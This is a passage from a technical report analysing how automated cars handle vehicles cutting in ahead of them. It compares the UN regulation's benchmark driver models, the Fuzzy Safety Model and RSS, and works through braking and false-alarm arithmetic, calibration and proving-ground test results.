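| 10 m/s | 11.5 m | 16.2 m | 18.6 m |
| 20 m/s | 36.2 m | 45.7 m | 50.5 m |

In a slow merge, most of the simulated driver's fixed delay passes before the car reaches the line, while in a fast one nearly all of it comes afterwards. If the car merges from 15 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s, a collision is therefore preventable at a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s but not at 1 m/s. Approval authorities choose the parameters of each test, and the regulation requires them to vary the sideways speed, the gap and the closing speed.

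Above a closing speed of about 100 km/h, the simulated driver has to start braking more than two seconds from collision to avoid a crash. But under the two-second condition, it doesn't brake until the time to collision is below two seconds. Taken literally, the model would make every cut-in at these speeds unpreventable, even one that began hundreds of metres ahead. The example charts in the annex stop at 60 km/h, where this problem can't arise.

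### The Fuzzy Safety Model

"Performance model 2" is the Fuzzy Safety Model, for which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre publishes the software. Its simulated driver brakes gently for a small risk and harder for a larger one, and doesn't wait for the other car to leave a wandering zone. Instead, the model extrapolates both cars' movements and checks whether the other car would enter the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle had passed it:

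sideways distance / sideways speed < (gap + length of both cars) / closing speed + 0.1

If so, the model compares the gap with two distances. With u as the ego vehicle's speed and v as the other car's:

safe distance = 0.75 · u + u² / (2 · 4) − v² / (2 · 7) + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75 · u + u² / (2 · 6) − v² / (2 · 7)

The safe and unsafe distances both assume that the merging car suddenly brakes at 7 m/s² and that the ego vehicle responds after 0.75 seconds. At the safe distance, comfortable braking at 4 m/s² avoids a collision by 2 metres. At the unsafe distance, the ego vehicle needs its maximum braking of 6 m/s². Between the two distances, the simulated driver's braking rises from zero to 4 m/s² as the gap shrinks. A second measure assumes that the merging car keeps its speed, and raises the braking towards 6 m/s² when a collision is close.

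In the example with a 22-metre gap, the safe distance is 108 metres and the unsafe distance is 69 metres, so the model requires braking of at least 4 m/s² as soon as the car cutting in starts to move sideways. Braking begins 0.75 seconds later, when the gap is 14.5 metres. Even at 4 m/s², the ego vehicle needs only 14.1 metres, so it avoids the collision. This cut-in is therefore preventable under the second model but not under the first, and the regulation allows authorities to take guidance from either.

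Because the second model responds early, it also reacts to harmless drifting. Suppose the other car is 100 metres ahead, still 10 m/s slower, and both cars are 4.5 metres long. A sideways speed of 0.16 m/s is enough to pass the first check, and the ego vehicle then brakes at about 1 m/s², although few people would brake for such a slow drift that far ahead.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. It is a set of rules for keeping safe distances and for deciding who is at fault when somebody breaks them. For a car that follows another, the minimum distance is:

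d = u · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (u + a · ρ)² / (2b) − v² / (2B)

The rear car may accelerate at rate a for ρ seconds before it responds, and then brakes at rate b or harder. The front car brakes at rate B. With the Fuzzy Safety Model's values and no acceleration, the required distance is 106 metres, which is exactly that model's safe distance without the extra 2 metres. If the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² before it responds, the distance rises to almost 120 metres.

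The two methods use the distance differently. RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when the sideways distance is also too small, and the ego vehicle must then brake at b or harder. The Fuzzy Safety Model can respond, with varying strength, while the other car is still far to the side.

RSS also doesn't establish whether a human could have avoided the collision. In the example, a driver who cuts in 22 metres ahead has broken the distance rule and is at fault, although the ego vehicle still has to brake. Assigning fault may help a court or an insurer, but an approval authority needs to know whether the ego vehicle should have been able to avoid the crash.

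### The simulated drivers against real ones

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) compared both UN models with drivers who had narrowly avoided a crash. Recordings of these drivers came from SHRP2, an American study that monitored the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. The researchers used 38 cut-ins in which the driver had braked in time, and excluded cases where the driver was distracted or had mainly steered away.

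For each event, they reconstructed the other car's path from the video and removed the real driver's response, so that the ego vehicle kept a constant speed. Without braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision. They then let each simulated driver control the braking.

| | Real drivers | Model 1 | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median start of braking, compared with the real driver | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
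| Other car's nearest corner when braking started (median) | 23 cm before the line | 24 cm past the line | 30 cm before the line |
| Braked before the other car reached the line | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

(The timings for Model 1 cover 34 events, because it never braked in the other four. None of those four ended in a collision.)

In all three collisions, the other car moved sideways relatively fast. Model 1 takes as long to respond to a sudden swerve as to a slow merge, while people probably respond faster when a situation is more urgent. Olleja and colleagues conclude that Model 1 does not represent a competent and careful driver. A benchmark that responds too slowly classes avoidable collisions as unpreventable, so an unsafe car could be approved.

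However, the comparison is somewhat biased against the model. Choosing near-crashes guarantees that every real driver avoided a collision, because those who failed in similar situations crashed. The researchers also timed the human response from the first deceleration of 0.2 m/s², which a driver can produce by easing off the accelerator, while the model has no such gentle phase. The sample is also small, and three collisions in 24 dangerous events are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 32%.

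The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every collision, but in five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver. In one, it braked for a car still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues consider it overly careful. They point out that a model that slows down for an early, harmless drift may have extra room when the car later swerves in. It would then classify the collision as preventable, even though a careful human who had reasonably ignored the drift could not have avoided it.

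SHRP2 is not ideal for judging whether a response is too early. The project found its near-crashes partly by searching for hard braking, so it might have missed drivers who foresaw the cut-in and slowed gently. Recordings of ordinary traffic, such as the highD drone recordings, provide better evidence. Mattas and colleagues ran the Fuzzy Safety Model on highD and found many cases in which it braked for a neighbouring vehicle that never crossed the lane line.

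### No credit for looking ahead

The formula and Model 1 both count response time from when the other car visibly moves sideways, even if its turn signal was already on or there was a slow lorry ahead of it. In the Alcalá recording where the signal came on 2.4 seconds before the car moved, the simulated driver would not have reacted to the signal during that time.

A purely reactive car can therefore meet the standard. In the hardest case that the formula covers, it has 0.72 seconds of visible movement before the reference point and another 0.35 seconds before it needs full braking. The total of 1.07 seconds is demanding for a person but feasible for a computer with good sensors. A car that predicts the cut-in two seconds earlier gets the same pass, even if it also avoids the collision from 22 metres, where Model 1 fails. According to the annex, however, automated cars may be able to prevent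 some collisions that people can't.

If a car moved steadily sideways and reached the line in 2.9 seconds, the average in the Spanish recordings, the benchmark, Model 1, would recognise the cut-in about 1.9 seconds before the crossing. The Alcalá group's classifiers recognised lane changes an average of 2.09 seconds before the crossing with ResNet50 as a detector and 2.69 seconds with ResNet101 as a predictor. These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that a classifier which only detects lane changes recognises them only slightly earlier than the benchmark.

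Other parts of the United Nations regulation do require the system to show "anticipatory behaviour" towards vehicles that cut in, so that it drives smoothly and reduces the risk before a situation becomes critical. The system must also avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. A strict authority could use this second requirement to hold a predictive car to a higher standard than a reactive one, but the regulation gives no number for either requirement.

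The regulation is more specific about the automated car's own lane changes. Before moving over, the car must assess whether another vehicle might enter the same space, based on that vehicle's turn signal, its movement and the surrounding traffic. Lane-change predictors use the same evidence. A manufacturer whose system changes lanes therefore already needs some form of intention prediction, and could also use it for cut-ins.

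False alarms receive less attention. The minimum set of track tests checks that the car doesn't brake hard for a manhole lid or a small branch. It has no equivalent test for a neighbouring car that drifts towards the line and then stays in its lane, which is the case most likely to cause a false prediction of a cut-in.

### Newer rules

The cut-in rule appears to have stayed the same since 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, includes four supplements, the last adopted in June 2025. Their summaries cover matters such as data storage, electromagnetic interference and the system's own lane changes, but not cut-ins. A proposed fifth supplement, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane keeping systems already approved under a new, broader regulation.

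The UN's vehicle forum adopted that broader regulation in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the new framework the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives the regulation's number as 185. The January draft of the accompanying global technical regulation keeps the human benchmark. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the draft's central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

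The method of proof has changed more. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the new rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough. For cut-ins, a manufacturer would have to argue that its car does at least as well as a careful driver.

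That makes the choice of benchmark more open. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver standard, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could use a simulated reference driver or an approach based on behaviour. The behaviour-based approach might let a manufacturer present early, gentle braking as evidence of careful driving. But a manufacturer could instead choose a slow reference driver like Model 1, unless the authority objects.

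The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets an absolute standard for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. They must avoid all collisions with road users who cut in or cross their path, whether or not a human could have done so. From 30 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs almost 6 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. If somebody might appear closer than that, the car can comply only by slowing down beforehand, so the regulation requires it to adapt its speed "in an anticipatory manner".

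## How do late, missed and false predictions change the safety margin?

When a slower vehicle cuts in, the ego vehicle keeps closing the gap at full closing speed until it starts to brake. The closing speed then falls steadily to zero. If v is the closing speed, t the delay before braking and b the braking rate, the gap used up before the speeds match is:

gap used up = v · t + v² / (2b)

The second term is the average closing speed during braking, v / 2, multiplied by the braking time, v / b. The cut-in formula in the UN regulation has the same form.

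If a car is closing on another vehicle at 8 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², it uses up 16 metres of the gap with a 1-second delay and 9.6 metres with a 0.2-second delay. An initial gap of 18 metres therefore leaves a safety margin of 2 metres with the longer delay and 8.4 metres with the shorter one. If the initial gap is 12 metres, the shorter delay leaves 2.4 metres, but with the longer delay the car hits the other vehicle at a closing speed of 5.7 m/s (20 km/h).

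A car can make up for a delay by braking harder. With a gap d, the braking it needs is:

b = v² / (2 · (d − v · t))

| Delay | Braking needed from an 18-metre gap |
|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 3.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 5.3 m/s² |
| 1.75 s | 8.0 m/s² |
| 2 s | 16.0 m/s² |

Most cars can brake at 8 to 10 m/s² on a dry road, so one extra second of delay turns ordinary braking into a crash. The figures are for a merging car that keeps its speed. If it brakes after moving over, the ego vehicle needs more room.

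An earlier warning adds more distance to the safety margin when the closing speed is higher. The Alcalá group's ResNet101 predictor flagged lane changes 0.6 seconds earlier on average than the group's ResNet50 detector. That adds 4.8 metres at a closing speed of 8 m/s, but only 1.2 metres at 2 m/s.

In *Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested a method for estimating collision risk on 33 simulated cut-ins that all ended in a crash. The method forecasts the other car's accelerations with an LSTM and adds up the probability of every future position in which the two cars would overlap. Its estimated collision probability passed 20% an average of 0.76 seconds earlier than that of an older method that does not anticipate lane changes. The cars were closing at 2 to 4 m/s, so the extra time was equivalent to 1.5 to 3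 metres of distance.

In the event described in detail, the gap was about 7 metres when the new method's estimate passed 20% and about 4 metres when the old one's did. At a closing speed of 3 m/s, a car that responded at once would have needed to brake at only 0.7 m/s² with the new method or 1.0 m/s² with the old one. Both warnings came early enough, and the earlier one would mainly have made the braking gentler. The test contained no harmless encounters, so it doesn't measure how often the estimate would pass 20% without reason.

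### Cruise control with a sensing delay

*Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* examines the effect of timing in a fuller model of cruise control. The simulated car tries to keep a fixed time gap, and it responds to errors in distance and speed using parameters that researchers had fitted to commercial ACC cars. With a sensing delay, the car keeps following its old leader for up to 0.3 seconds after the cut-in. With anticipation, it switches to the merging car earlier by a chosen amount of time.

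In one example, both cars drive at 20 m/s, and the merging car brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds after it moves over. The smallest gap is 3.43 metres without delay and 0.77 metres with a delay of 0.3 seconds. Adding one second of anticipation to the delayed system raises the smallest gap to 7.12 metres.

The main result comes from a harsher case, in which the merging car is 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle and 5 metres closer than the desired gap. The car the ego vehicle was following is faster and further away than it should be, so the ego vehicle is speeding up as the other car moves in. With a 0.3-second sensing delay, 0.3 seconds of anticipation lowered the probability of a collision by 80%, and 0.6 seconds lowered it by 91%.

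Without the sensing delay, none of these simulated cut-ins ended in a collision. At these closing speeds, the gap shrinks by only about two metres in 0.3 seconds, so many of the scenes must have been borderline between a near miss and a crash. Anticipation helps most in such scenes. It adds little safety in an easy cut-in and may come too late in a more violent one, so the 91% doesn't apply to cut-ins in general.

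The simulation may also count part of the sensing delay twice. The researchers added a 0.3-second delay, but the commercial cars presumably had sensing delays of their own, which the fitted parameters may already reflect. With the added delay, 126 of the 334 fitted parameter sets made the car unstable, meaning that its distance to the car ahead swung more and more widely. The collision tests used only the stable sets.

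The 91% also assumes that the system foresees every cut-in. A later part of the paper, which tests anticipation of up to two seconds, does allow for errors, but it takes a prediction accuracy of 99.7% from another research group's work. ResNet50 recognised 87.3% of lane changes in the Alcalá recordings. If a system foresaw that share of cut-ins and the rest kept their original risk, the reduction would be:

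0.873 × 91% = 79%

Even this is probably too optimistic, because the cut-ins a classifier misses are unlikely to be a random sample. In the Alcalá recordings, one driver forced their way into a very short gap, and the warning came only 0.1 seconds before the car crossed the line.

The same part of the paper treats false alarms as adding no collision risk. That holds in the simulation, which has no vehicle behind the ego vehicle.

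### 17 true alarms and 152 false ones

Suppose a car meets 1,000 vehicles in neighbouring lanes, and 20 of them cut in. Its classifier gets 87.3% of lane changes and 84.5% of lane-keeping cases right, as ResNet50 did:

true alarms = 20 × 0.873 ≈ 17

false alarms = 980 × 0.155 ≈ 152

The car misses two or three cut-ins. Although the classifier is right about 85% of the time, only about one alarm in ten is correct. Detecting every cut-in would add fewer than three true alarms. To make half of the alarms correct, the designers would have to lower the false-alarm rate from 15.5% to 1.8%.

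Fewer alarms may affect the car, since some predict a move away from its lane. If half of the false alarms predicted such a move, 76 would remain, which is still more than four for every true alarm.

In *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) give the same reason for looking at precision as well as the false-alarm rate. Safe moments are so common that a system can have a low false-alarm rate and still raise most of its alarms in safe situations. Their simulated data contain 50 crashes in about 2,000 kilometres. Crashes are far rarer on real roads, so any warning system would have lower precision there than in their test.

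### What needless braking costs

A false alarm takes its toll behind the car. Suppose the driver behind copies the ego vehicle's braking exactly, but r seconds later. The gap between them then shrinks by:

gap lost behind = speed lost · r

If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² for two seconds, it loses 8 m/s. A driver behind who responds 1.5 seconds later ends up 12 metres closer. That is tolerable at a normal motorway distance, but a driver who was following at 10 metres would hit the car. If the ego vehicle only eases off at 1 m/s² for two seconds, the gap shrinks by 3 metres. With a loaded lorry behind, the gap would shrink by more than these figures because the lorry can't brake as hard.

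The best official evidence on unexpected braking comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It covers cruise control and emergency braking, not lane-change prediction, but unexpected braking creates the same problem for the traffic behind whatever triggers it.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after 354 complaints in nine months (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). Owners reported that the cars braked without warning at motorway speed while functions such as adaptive cruise control were on, often several times in one drive. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) describes Daimler lorries that braked with nothing apparent in their way. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles because front-camera software could apply the brakes too early (NHTSA, 2026). Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over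 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026) gives the number of reports and crashes.

| Vehicles | Number affected | Reports | Reports with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, when the investigation opened | 416,000 | 354 | 0 |
| Daimler lorries | 250,000 | 347 | 24 |
| Hyundai | 421,078 | 376 | 4 |

In all four Hyundai crashes, a closely following vehicle hit the back of the car. Thirteen of the Daimler reports allege an injury, and one involves a death. Daimler told the regulator that most false activations are very brief and slow the lorry by 5 mph (8 km/h). By the formula above, that reduces the margin behind the lorry by about 3.4 metres if the next driver responds after 1.5 seconds. Wabco's OnGuard had a significantly lower rate of complaints than the other emergency braking systems fitted to the lorries.

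The Tesla case ended without a recall order. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the regulator closed the investigation in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low. According to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026), Tesla had issued a software update in early 2022, and reports of unexpected braking fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The regulator also found that the braking had not brought following vehicles much closer to the Teslas.

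These counts don't give the risk of a crash per false activation. Drivers who crash are more likely to file a report than drivers who are only frightened, and a reported crash wasn't necessarily caused by the braking. The three cases do agree with the calculation that brief, mild braking is mostly harmless and that the danger is greatest when another vehicle is close behind.

Needless braking is a problem even if no vehicle is behind. It is uncomfortable, and a driver who gets tired of it may switch the system off, which also removes the protection against real cut-ins. If a system prevented 79% of cut-in collisions when switched on, but a third of drivers had turned it off, it would prevent only 53% across all drivers.

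### Misses with and without a backup

In the 18-metre example, the effect of a missed prediction depends on whether the car has a reactive backup system. If the car predicts the cut-in and responds within 0.2 seconds, it keeps a margin of 8.4 metres. If the predictor misses the cut-in but a reactive system starts braking after one second, the margin is 2 metres. With no backup, the car hits the other vehicle after 2.25 seconds at the full closing speed of 8 m/s.

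A backup doesn't always respond within a second, however. The commercial cruise control that Lee and colleagues describe waits until the merging car is fully inside the lane. Yan and colleagues show how three common measures of danger behaved in a simulated cut-in that ended in a crash:

- Time to collision raised no alarm when it was needed, because the software compared the ego vehicle only with vehicles in its own lane.
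- A measure from the German PEGASUS project assumed that the other car would keep its speed and direction. It therefore found that the ego vehicle could still steer away.
- MPrISM, a measure developed by NHTSA, assumes that one nearby vehicle will do the worst thing it can. It raised an alarm, but only at the moment when the crash had become unavoidable.

To find that moment, the researchers take the recorded paths of all other vehicles and search for any combination of braking and steering that would have kept the ego vehicle from crashing. If there is none, the alarm comes too late to prevent the crash. It may still count as correct in an accuracy score, just as tests of lane-change classifiers count a prediction made just before the vehicle crosses the line.

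MPrISM detected more of the dangerous moments than the other two measures, but it also raised a false alarm when a car moved into the neighbouring lane and stayed there, and another when the ego vehicle was only overtaking. A backup that catches missed cut-ins by assuming the worst case therefore brings back the needless braking.

The backup also helps less if it fails for the same reasons as the predictor. Suppose the predictor misses 12.7% of cut-ins and the backup misses 5%. If the failures are independent, both miss the same cut-in about 0.6% of the time. If a hidden car or a lost radar target causes both to fail, that could rise to as much as 5%.

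### Half a metre near the lane line

An error in a vehicle's forecast position matters most when it changes which lane the vehicle seems to be in. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, an error of half a metre along the road changes the time to collision by 0.06 seconds, but the same error sideways can make a vehicle in the next lane seem to be cutting in.

A car 1.8 metres wide, driving in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, has its side 85 centimetres from the line. The table gives the chance that the forecast puts part of the car over the line when the car will stay in its lane. It assumes that the forecast's sideways error is bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 20 or 50 centimetres.

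| Actual position of the car | Its side to the line | Error of 20 cm | Error of 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle | 85 cm | Almost 0 | 4% |
| 37.5 cm off centre | 47.5 cm | 1% | 17% |
| 65 cm off centre | 20 cm | 16% | 34% |

Under the UN regulation's first driver model, an offset of 37.5 centimetres still counts as normal wandering. With the larger error, a system that braked whenever the forecast crossed the line would brake for one in six cars at that offset.

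Errors of this size are realistic. The six-level Alcalá network had a mean sideways error of 53 centimetres after two seconds on recordings from a car in traffic. Wang and colleagues report a mean position error of 34 centimetres after two seconds, but they used drone recordings, in which the starting positions are nearly exact. The same errors also cause missed cut-ins when the forecast leaves a merging car on the wrong side of the line.

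### Missing measurements and changing answers

Sensors also lose vehicles altogether. Kılınç and colleagues tested this on highD by deleting measurements of the target vehicle's neighbours, either at random in each frame or in bursts averaging one second. Repeating the last known value was the best way to fill the gaps. Even with 80% of the neighbour data missing, accuracy averaged over the three classes fell only from 94.5% to 94.1%.

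Another method filled in the values normally used for an empty space, and accuracy fell from 94.3% to 92.0%. It treats a hidden car as absent, which is the more dangerous mistake.

Data on the neighbouring vehicles mattered less than data on the target vehicle's own movement. When the researchers removed both, accuracy dropped to about 65%. Their recursive Bayesian filter, which is related to the Alcalá group's Markov chain, brought it back to about 85% if its memory covered at least 3.2 seconds. The system can therefore tolerate a short interruption. But the memory contains only observations from before the car disappeared, so the filter cannot predict a lane change that the driver decides on while hidden behind a lorry.

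The filter's output also changed about a third less often than that of a classifier that received ten recent frames at once, with similar accuracy. If a car brakes based on this output, each change could cause another jolt.

How early a system can usefully predict a lane change depends partly on how stable its predictions are. Kılınç and colleagues first counted a lane change as found if the correct prediction appeared at least once early enough, then repeated the count, accepting only predictions that lasted until the crossing. The filter had little or no advantage in the first count, but in the second it found more lane changes up to about three seconds ahead. It therefore helps a controller that waits for a steady signal, but may not help one that reacts to the first sign of a lane change.

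The filter was no more accurate overall than the best alternatives, and the researchers have not yet tested it in a car. It takes less than 0.02 milliseconds per frame on a laptop, so computing time is no obstacle.

### Probabilities that can't be taken at face value

A threshold is meaningful only if the probabilities are well calibrated. The usual measure of this is the expected calibration error. The software sorts predictions into groups by probability and compares each group's average prediction with the observed frequency:

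calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) · |predictedₖ − observedₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in group k and N is the total. Kılınç and colleagues corrected their probabilities with isotonic regression, which uses separate examples to estimate how often the predicted event happens at each predicted probability. It replaces each prediction with that frequency, without reversing the order of any two predictions. The correction hardly changed accuracy, but it reduced the error from 5.6 to 2.2 percentage points for their more accurate model, which uses decision trees, and from 9.3 to 3.6 points for a simpler one.

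A small average error can hide a large error in one range of predictions. Before the correction, when the tree model predicted a 20% to 40% chance of a lane change, lane changes followed considerably more often than that. A system set to respond at 35% would therefore have responded later than its designer intended.

Calibration also depends on how common lane changes are in the examples. Kılınç and colleagues trained their tree model on equal numbers of lane changes and lane-keeping cases. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for such a mixture and predicts a cut-in with a probability of 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 20 of 1,000 encounters on the road are cut-ins, the odds become:

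9 × 20 / 980 = 0.18

That is a probability of about 16%. If a controller treated the 90% as the true probability and braked hard, the other vehicle would stay in its lane about five times out of six. The correction is simple, but the designer needs to know how often vehicles really change lanes, which varies between a quiet motorway and a busy junction.

Errors can also enter after the prediction. Wang and colleagues calculate the probability of a collision at five future moments and combine the results as if they were independent. If the two cars have a 10% chance of overlapping at each of three moments, the formula gives:

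1 − 0.9³ = 27%

But the same few paths may cause the overlap at all three moments, and then the true probability is still 10%.

### Thresholds and graded responses

With reliable probabilities, a designer can derive the threshold from the costs. Let F be the cost of a needless response and M the harm that the response would prevent in a real cut-in. Responding is worthwhile when P · M is greater than (1 − P) · F, which gives:

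P > F / (F + M)

Suppose needless hard braking causes 20 units of harm, and necessary hard braking prevents 80. Hard braking is then justified when the alarm has at least a 20% chance of being correct. Easing off the accelerator might prevent only 50 units of harm but cause just 1 when needless, so its threshold is about 2%. The units are invented, and agreeing on real ones would be difficult, but the example shows why using a single threshold for every response is wasteful. In the base-rate calculation above, an alarm had a 10% chance of being correct, which is too low to justify hard braking but high enough to justify easing off.

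Easing off early can add a lot of room. In the example with a closing speed of 8 m/s, slowing at 1 m/s² for two seconds before the cut-in is certain reduces the closing speed to 6 m/s and leaves the gap 2 metres longer than it would have been. After a further delay of one second, the car needs 10.5 metres instead of 16. With the extra 2 metres of gap, the total gain is 7.5 metres. If the alarm was false, the gap to the vehicle behind shrinks by 3 metres, assuming the same 1.5-second response as before.

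The best threshold also depends on the system's task. Yan and colleagues argue that an onboard safety system should favour recall, while a test that grades a car's driving should favour precision. MPrISM raises an alarm when a worst-case collision is less than a set time away. On their data, a setting of 0.8 seconds gave the best balance, but that is late for comfortable braking. A longer setting found more dangerous moments but raised more false alarms.

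Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System*, designed a graded response for cars with a human driver. Control passes from the driver to the safety system over 3, 1 or 0.5 seconds, depending on the level of risk. They add a second measure to time to collision, the time that would be left to respond if the vehicle ahead suddenly braked at 7 m/s²:

time margin = (d + w² / 14 − u² / 14) / u

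Here d is the gap, u is the ego vehicle's speed and w is the other vehicle's speed. Two cars 10 metres apart have a time to collision of 10 seconds whether they drive at 31 and 30 m/s or at 6 and 5 m/s. The time margin is 0.18 seconds at the higher speeds and 1.5 seconds at the lower speeds.

The lowest risk level requires both measures to indicate danger, because either one alone would cause too many false alarms, while the highest level requires only one. The combination separated 75 dangerous car-following cases from 822 ordinary ones better than time to collision did. However, the thresholds came from the same 75 dangerous cases, so new cases would be a harder test.

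The scheme is less gradual for cut-ins. It starts assessing the risk only when the other car reaches the lane line, because most drivers braked at that point in the 326 Chinese cut-ins that Liu and colleagues studied. By then, a close cut-in may already be at the highest level. If the ego vehicle is driving at 28 m/s and a car at 20 m/s reaches the line 18 metres ahead, the time margin is −0.3 seconds, and the system takes over within half a second. A lane-change prediction could start the gentlest stage before the car reaches the line.

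### Counting only the errors that change the plan

The usual error measures treat every metre alike, but a planner doesn't. At a closing speed of 8 m/s and with no delay, the braking needed is v² / (2d). If the forecast places a merging car 11 metres ahead instead of 12, the planned braking rises by 0.24 m/s². The same one-metre error at 50 metres changes it by 0.013 m/s². A planning-aware measure therefore gives each error a weight:

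weight = change in the planned response / change in the forecast position

The error at 12 metres then counts about 18 times as much as the one at 50 metres, and an error for a car that stays two lanes away does not count at all.

This weighting fails for the worst kind of error. If the network forecasts that a car will stay in its lane and the car cuts in, the planner ignores the forecast car. Moving its forecast position slightly has no effect on the plan, so the missed cut-in gets a weight of zero. It is safer to run the planner twice, once with the forecast and once with the path that the other car actually took, and to compare how the two plans turn out in the recorded scene:

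planning error = cost of the plan from the forecast − cost of the plan from the actual path

When a predictor is scored by the plan made from its forecast, a missed cut-in scores badly because the plan ends in late braking or a crash, and a false alarm does because the car brakes needlessly. The score depends on the planner and on the penalties its designers chose, so two research groups could rank the same predictors differently.

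Yan and colleagues avoid that dependence by considering only whether an alarm came before the crash was unavoidable, which is a matter of physics. But they count every alarm in a trip without a crash as false, because they found no objective way to define a near miss. A car that braked for a dangerously close cut-in would lose points if the two vehicles would have missed each other anyway.

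## What happened when predictive cars were tested against cut-ins?

In 2020 the University of Alcalá group put its lane-change predictors into a real car and had a dummy car cut in ahead of it on a proving ground. The tests were part of BRAVE, an EU-funded project on making automated cars acceptable to the public. They took place at UTAC, a vehicle-testing centre near Paris that also works for Euro NCAP, Europe's safety-rating programme for new cars. BRAVE's *Newsletter Nº 5* (2020) describes a first campaign in February, adjustments to the car, and a final campaign in July. It reports 76 tests, which also covered pedestrians, cyclists and junctions.

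### The car, the dummy and the two responses

The group's car, DRIVERTIVE, can steer, accelerate and brake by itself. It carries a lidar, three radars and several cameras. For the cut-in tests it ran the ResNet50 intention classifier and the U-net, and the U-net's forecast of the radar map triggered the response. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues don't report separate results for the two networks, so it's unclear from the tests how much the radar forecast contributed.

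The dummy, called the Global Vehicle Target, is a lightweight imitation of a car on a flat robotic platform. If the ego vehicle fails to respond, it hits the dummy and rolls over the platform.

The ego vehicle drove at 50 km/h and the dummy at 10 km/h, in a lane that represented a motorway entry ramp. The gap between them therefore closed at 40 km/h, as it would if a car driving at 120 km/h came up behind one merging at 80 km/h. However, the lane change may have looked different from one on a motorway. A car that moves sideways at 1 m/s points about 20 degrees away from the direction of the lane when driving at 10 km/h, but less than 3 degrees at 80 km/h. Image classifiers seem to rely partly on the angle of a vehicle's body, so if the dummy pointed along its path, its lane change may have been easier to recognise than that of a real merging car.

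In one set-up, the ego vehicle had to brake and follow the dummy, and in the other it could steer into a free lane to its left.

The testers gave each set-up an easier and a harder timing, defined by the time to collision at the end of the dummy's lane change if neither vehicle changed speed. In the easier case this was 0 seconds, so the ego vehicle's front bumper would just touch the dummy's rear bumper as the dummy finished moving over. In the harder case it was −1.5 seconds, so the ego vehicle would reach the dummy 1.5 seconds before the lane change ended, while the dummy was still crossing the line or had only just crossed it.

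The braking set-up corresponds to Euro NCAP's Cut-in 50/10 test, but the steering set-up has no Euro NCAP equivalent. *Euro NCAP AD Highway Assist Systems, Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), an overview by the test equipment maker Humanetics, lists a time to collision of 0 seconds for Cut-in 50/10. The only other cut-in it lists has the ego vehicle at 120 km/h, the dummy at 70 km/h and a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

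Despite the similar number, the Euro NCAP test is much easier than BRAVE's harder case, the 50/10 test. If Euro NCAP also measures the time at the end of the lane change, a car that ignored the whole manoeuvre would still have 20.8 metres left and could avoid a collision by braking at 4.6 m/s² from that moment. In the 50/10 test, a car that waited as long would already be touching the dummy, so only the 50/10 test requires a response during the lane change.

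### Recognition after 0.77 seconds

DRIVERTIVE recognised the cut-ins an average of 0.77 seconds after the lane change began, compared with 1.56 seconds for the baseline, a Kalman filter. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues report 1.08 seconds for people. In the two runs they describe in detail, which used the steering set-up and the harder timing, the predictive system took 0.5 seconds and the Kalman filter took 1.2.

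All these times fall after the lane change had started, so on average the system detected the manoeuvre rather than predicting it, although the tests were meant to demonstrate prediction.

The paper plots the distance to the dummy for those two runs, but it doesn't state the closest distance or the deceleration for either set-up. The effect of the delays can still be estimated by assuming that the dummy took 3.76 seconds to change lane, the average in the PREVENTION recordings. The gap at the start would be 41.8 metres with the easier timing and 25.1 metres with the harder one. The table gives the constant braking that would just prevent contact if the brakes acted at the moment of recognition.

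| | Average delay | Gap used up by then | Braking needed, easier timing | Braking needed, harder timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVERTIVE | 0.77 s | 8.6 m | 1.9 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |
| People | 1.08 s | 12.0 m | 2.1 m/s² | 4.7 m/s² |
| Kalman filter | 1.56 s | 17.3 m | 2.5 m/s² | 7.9 m/s² |

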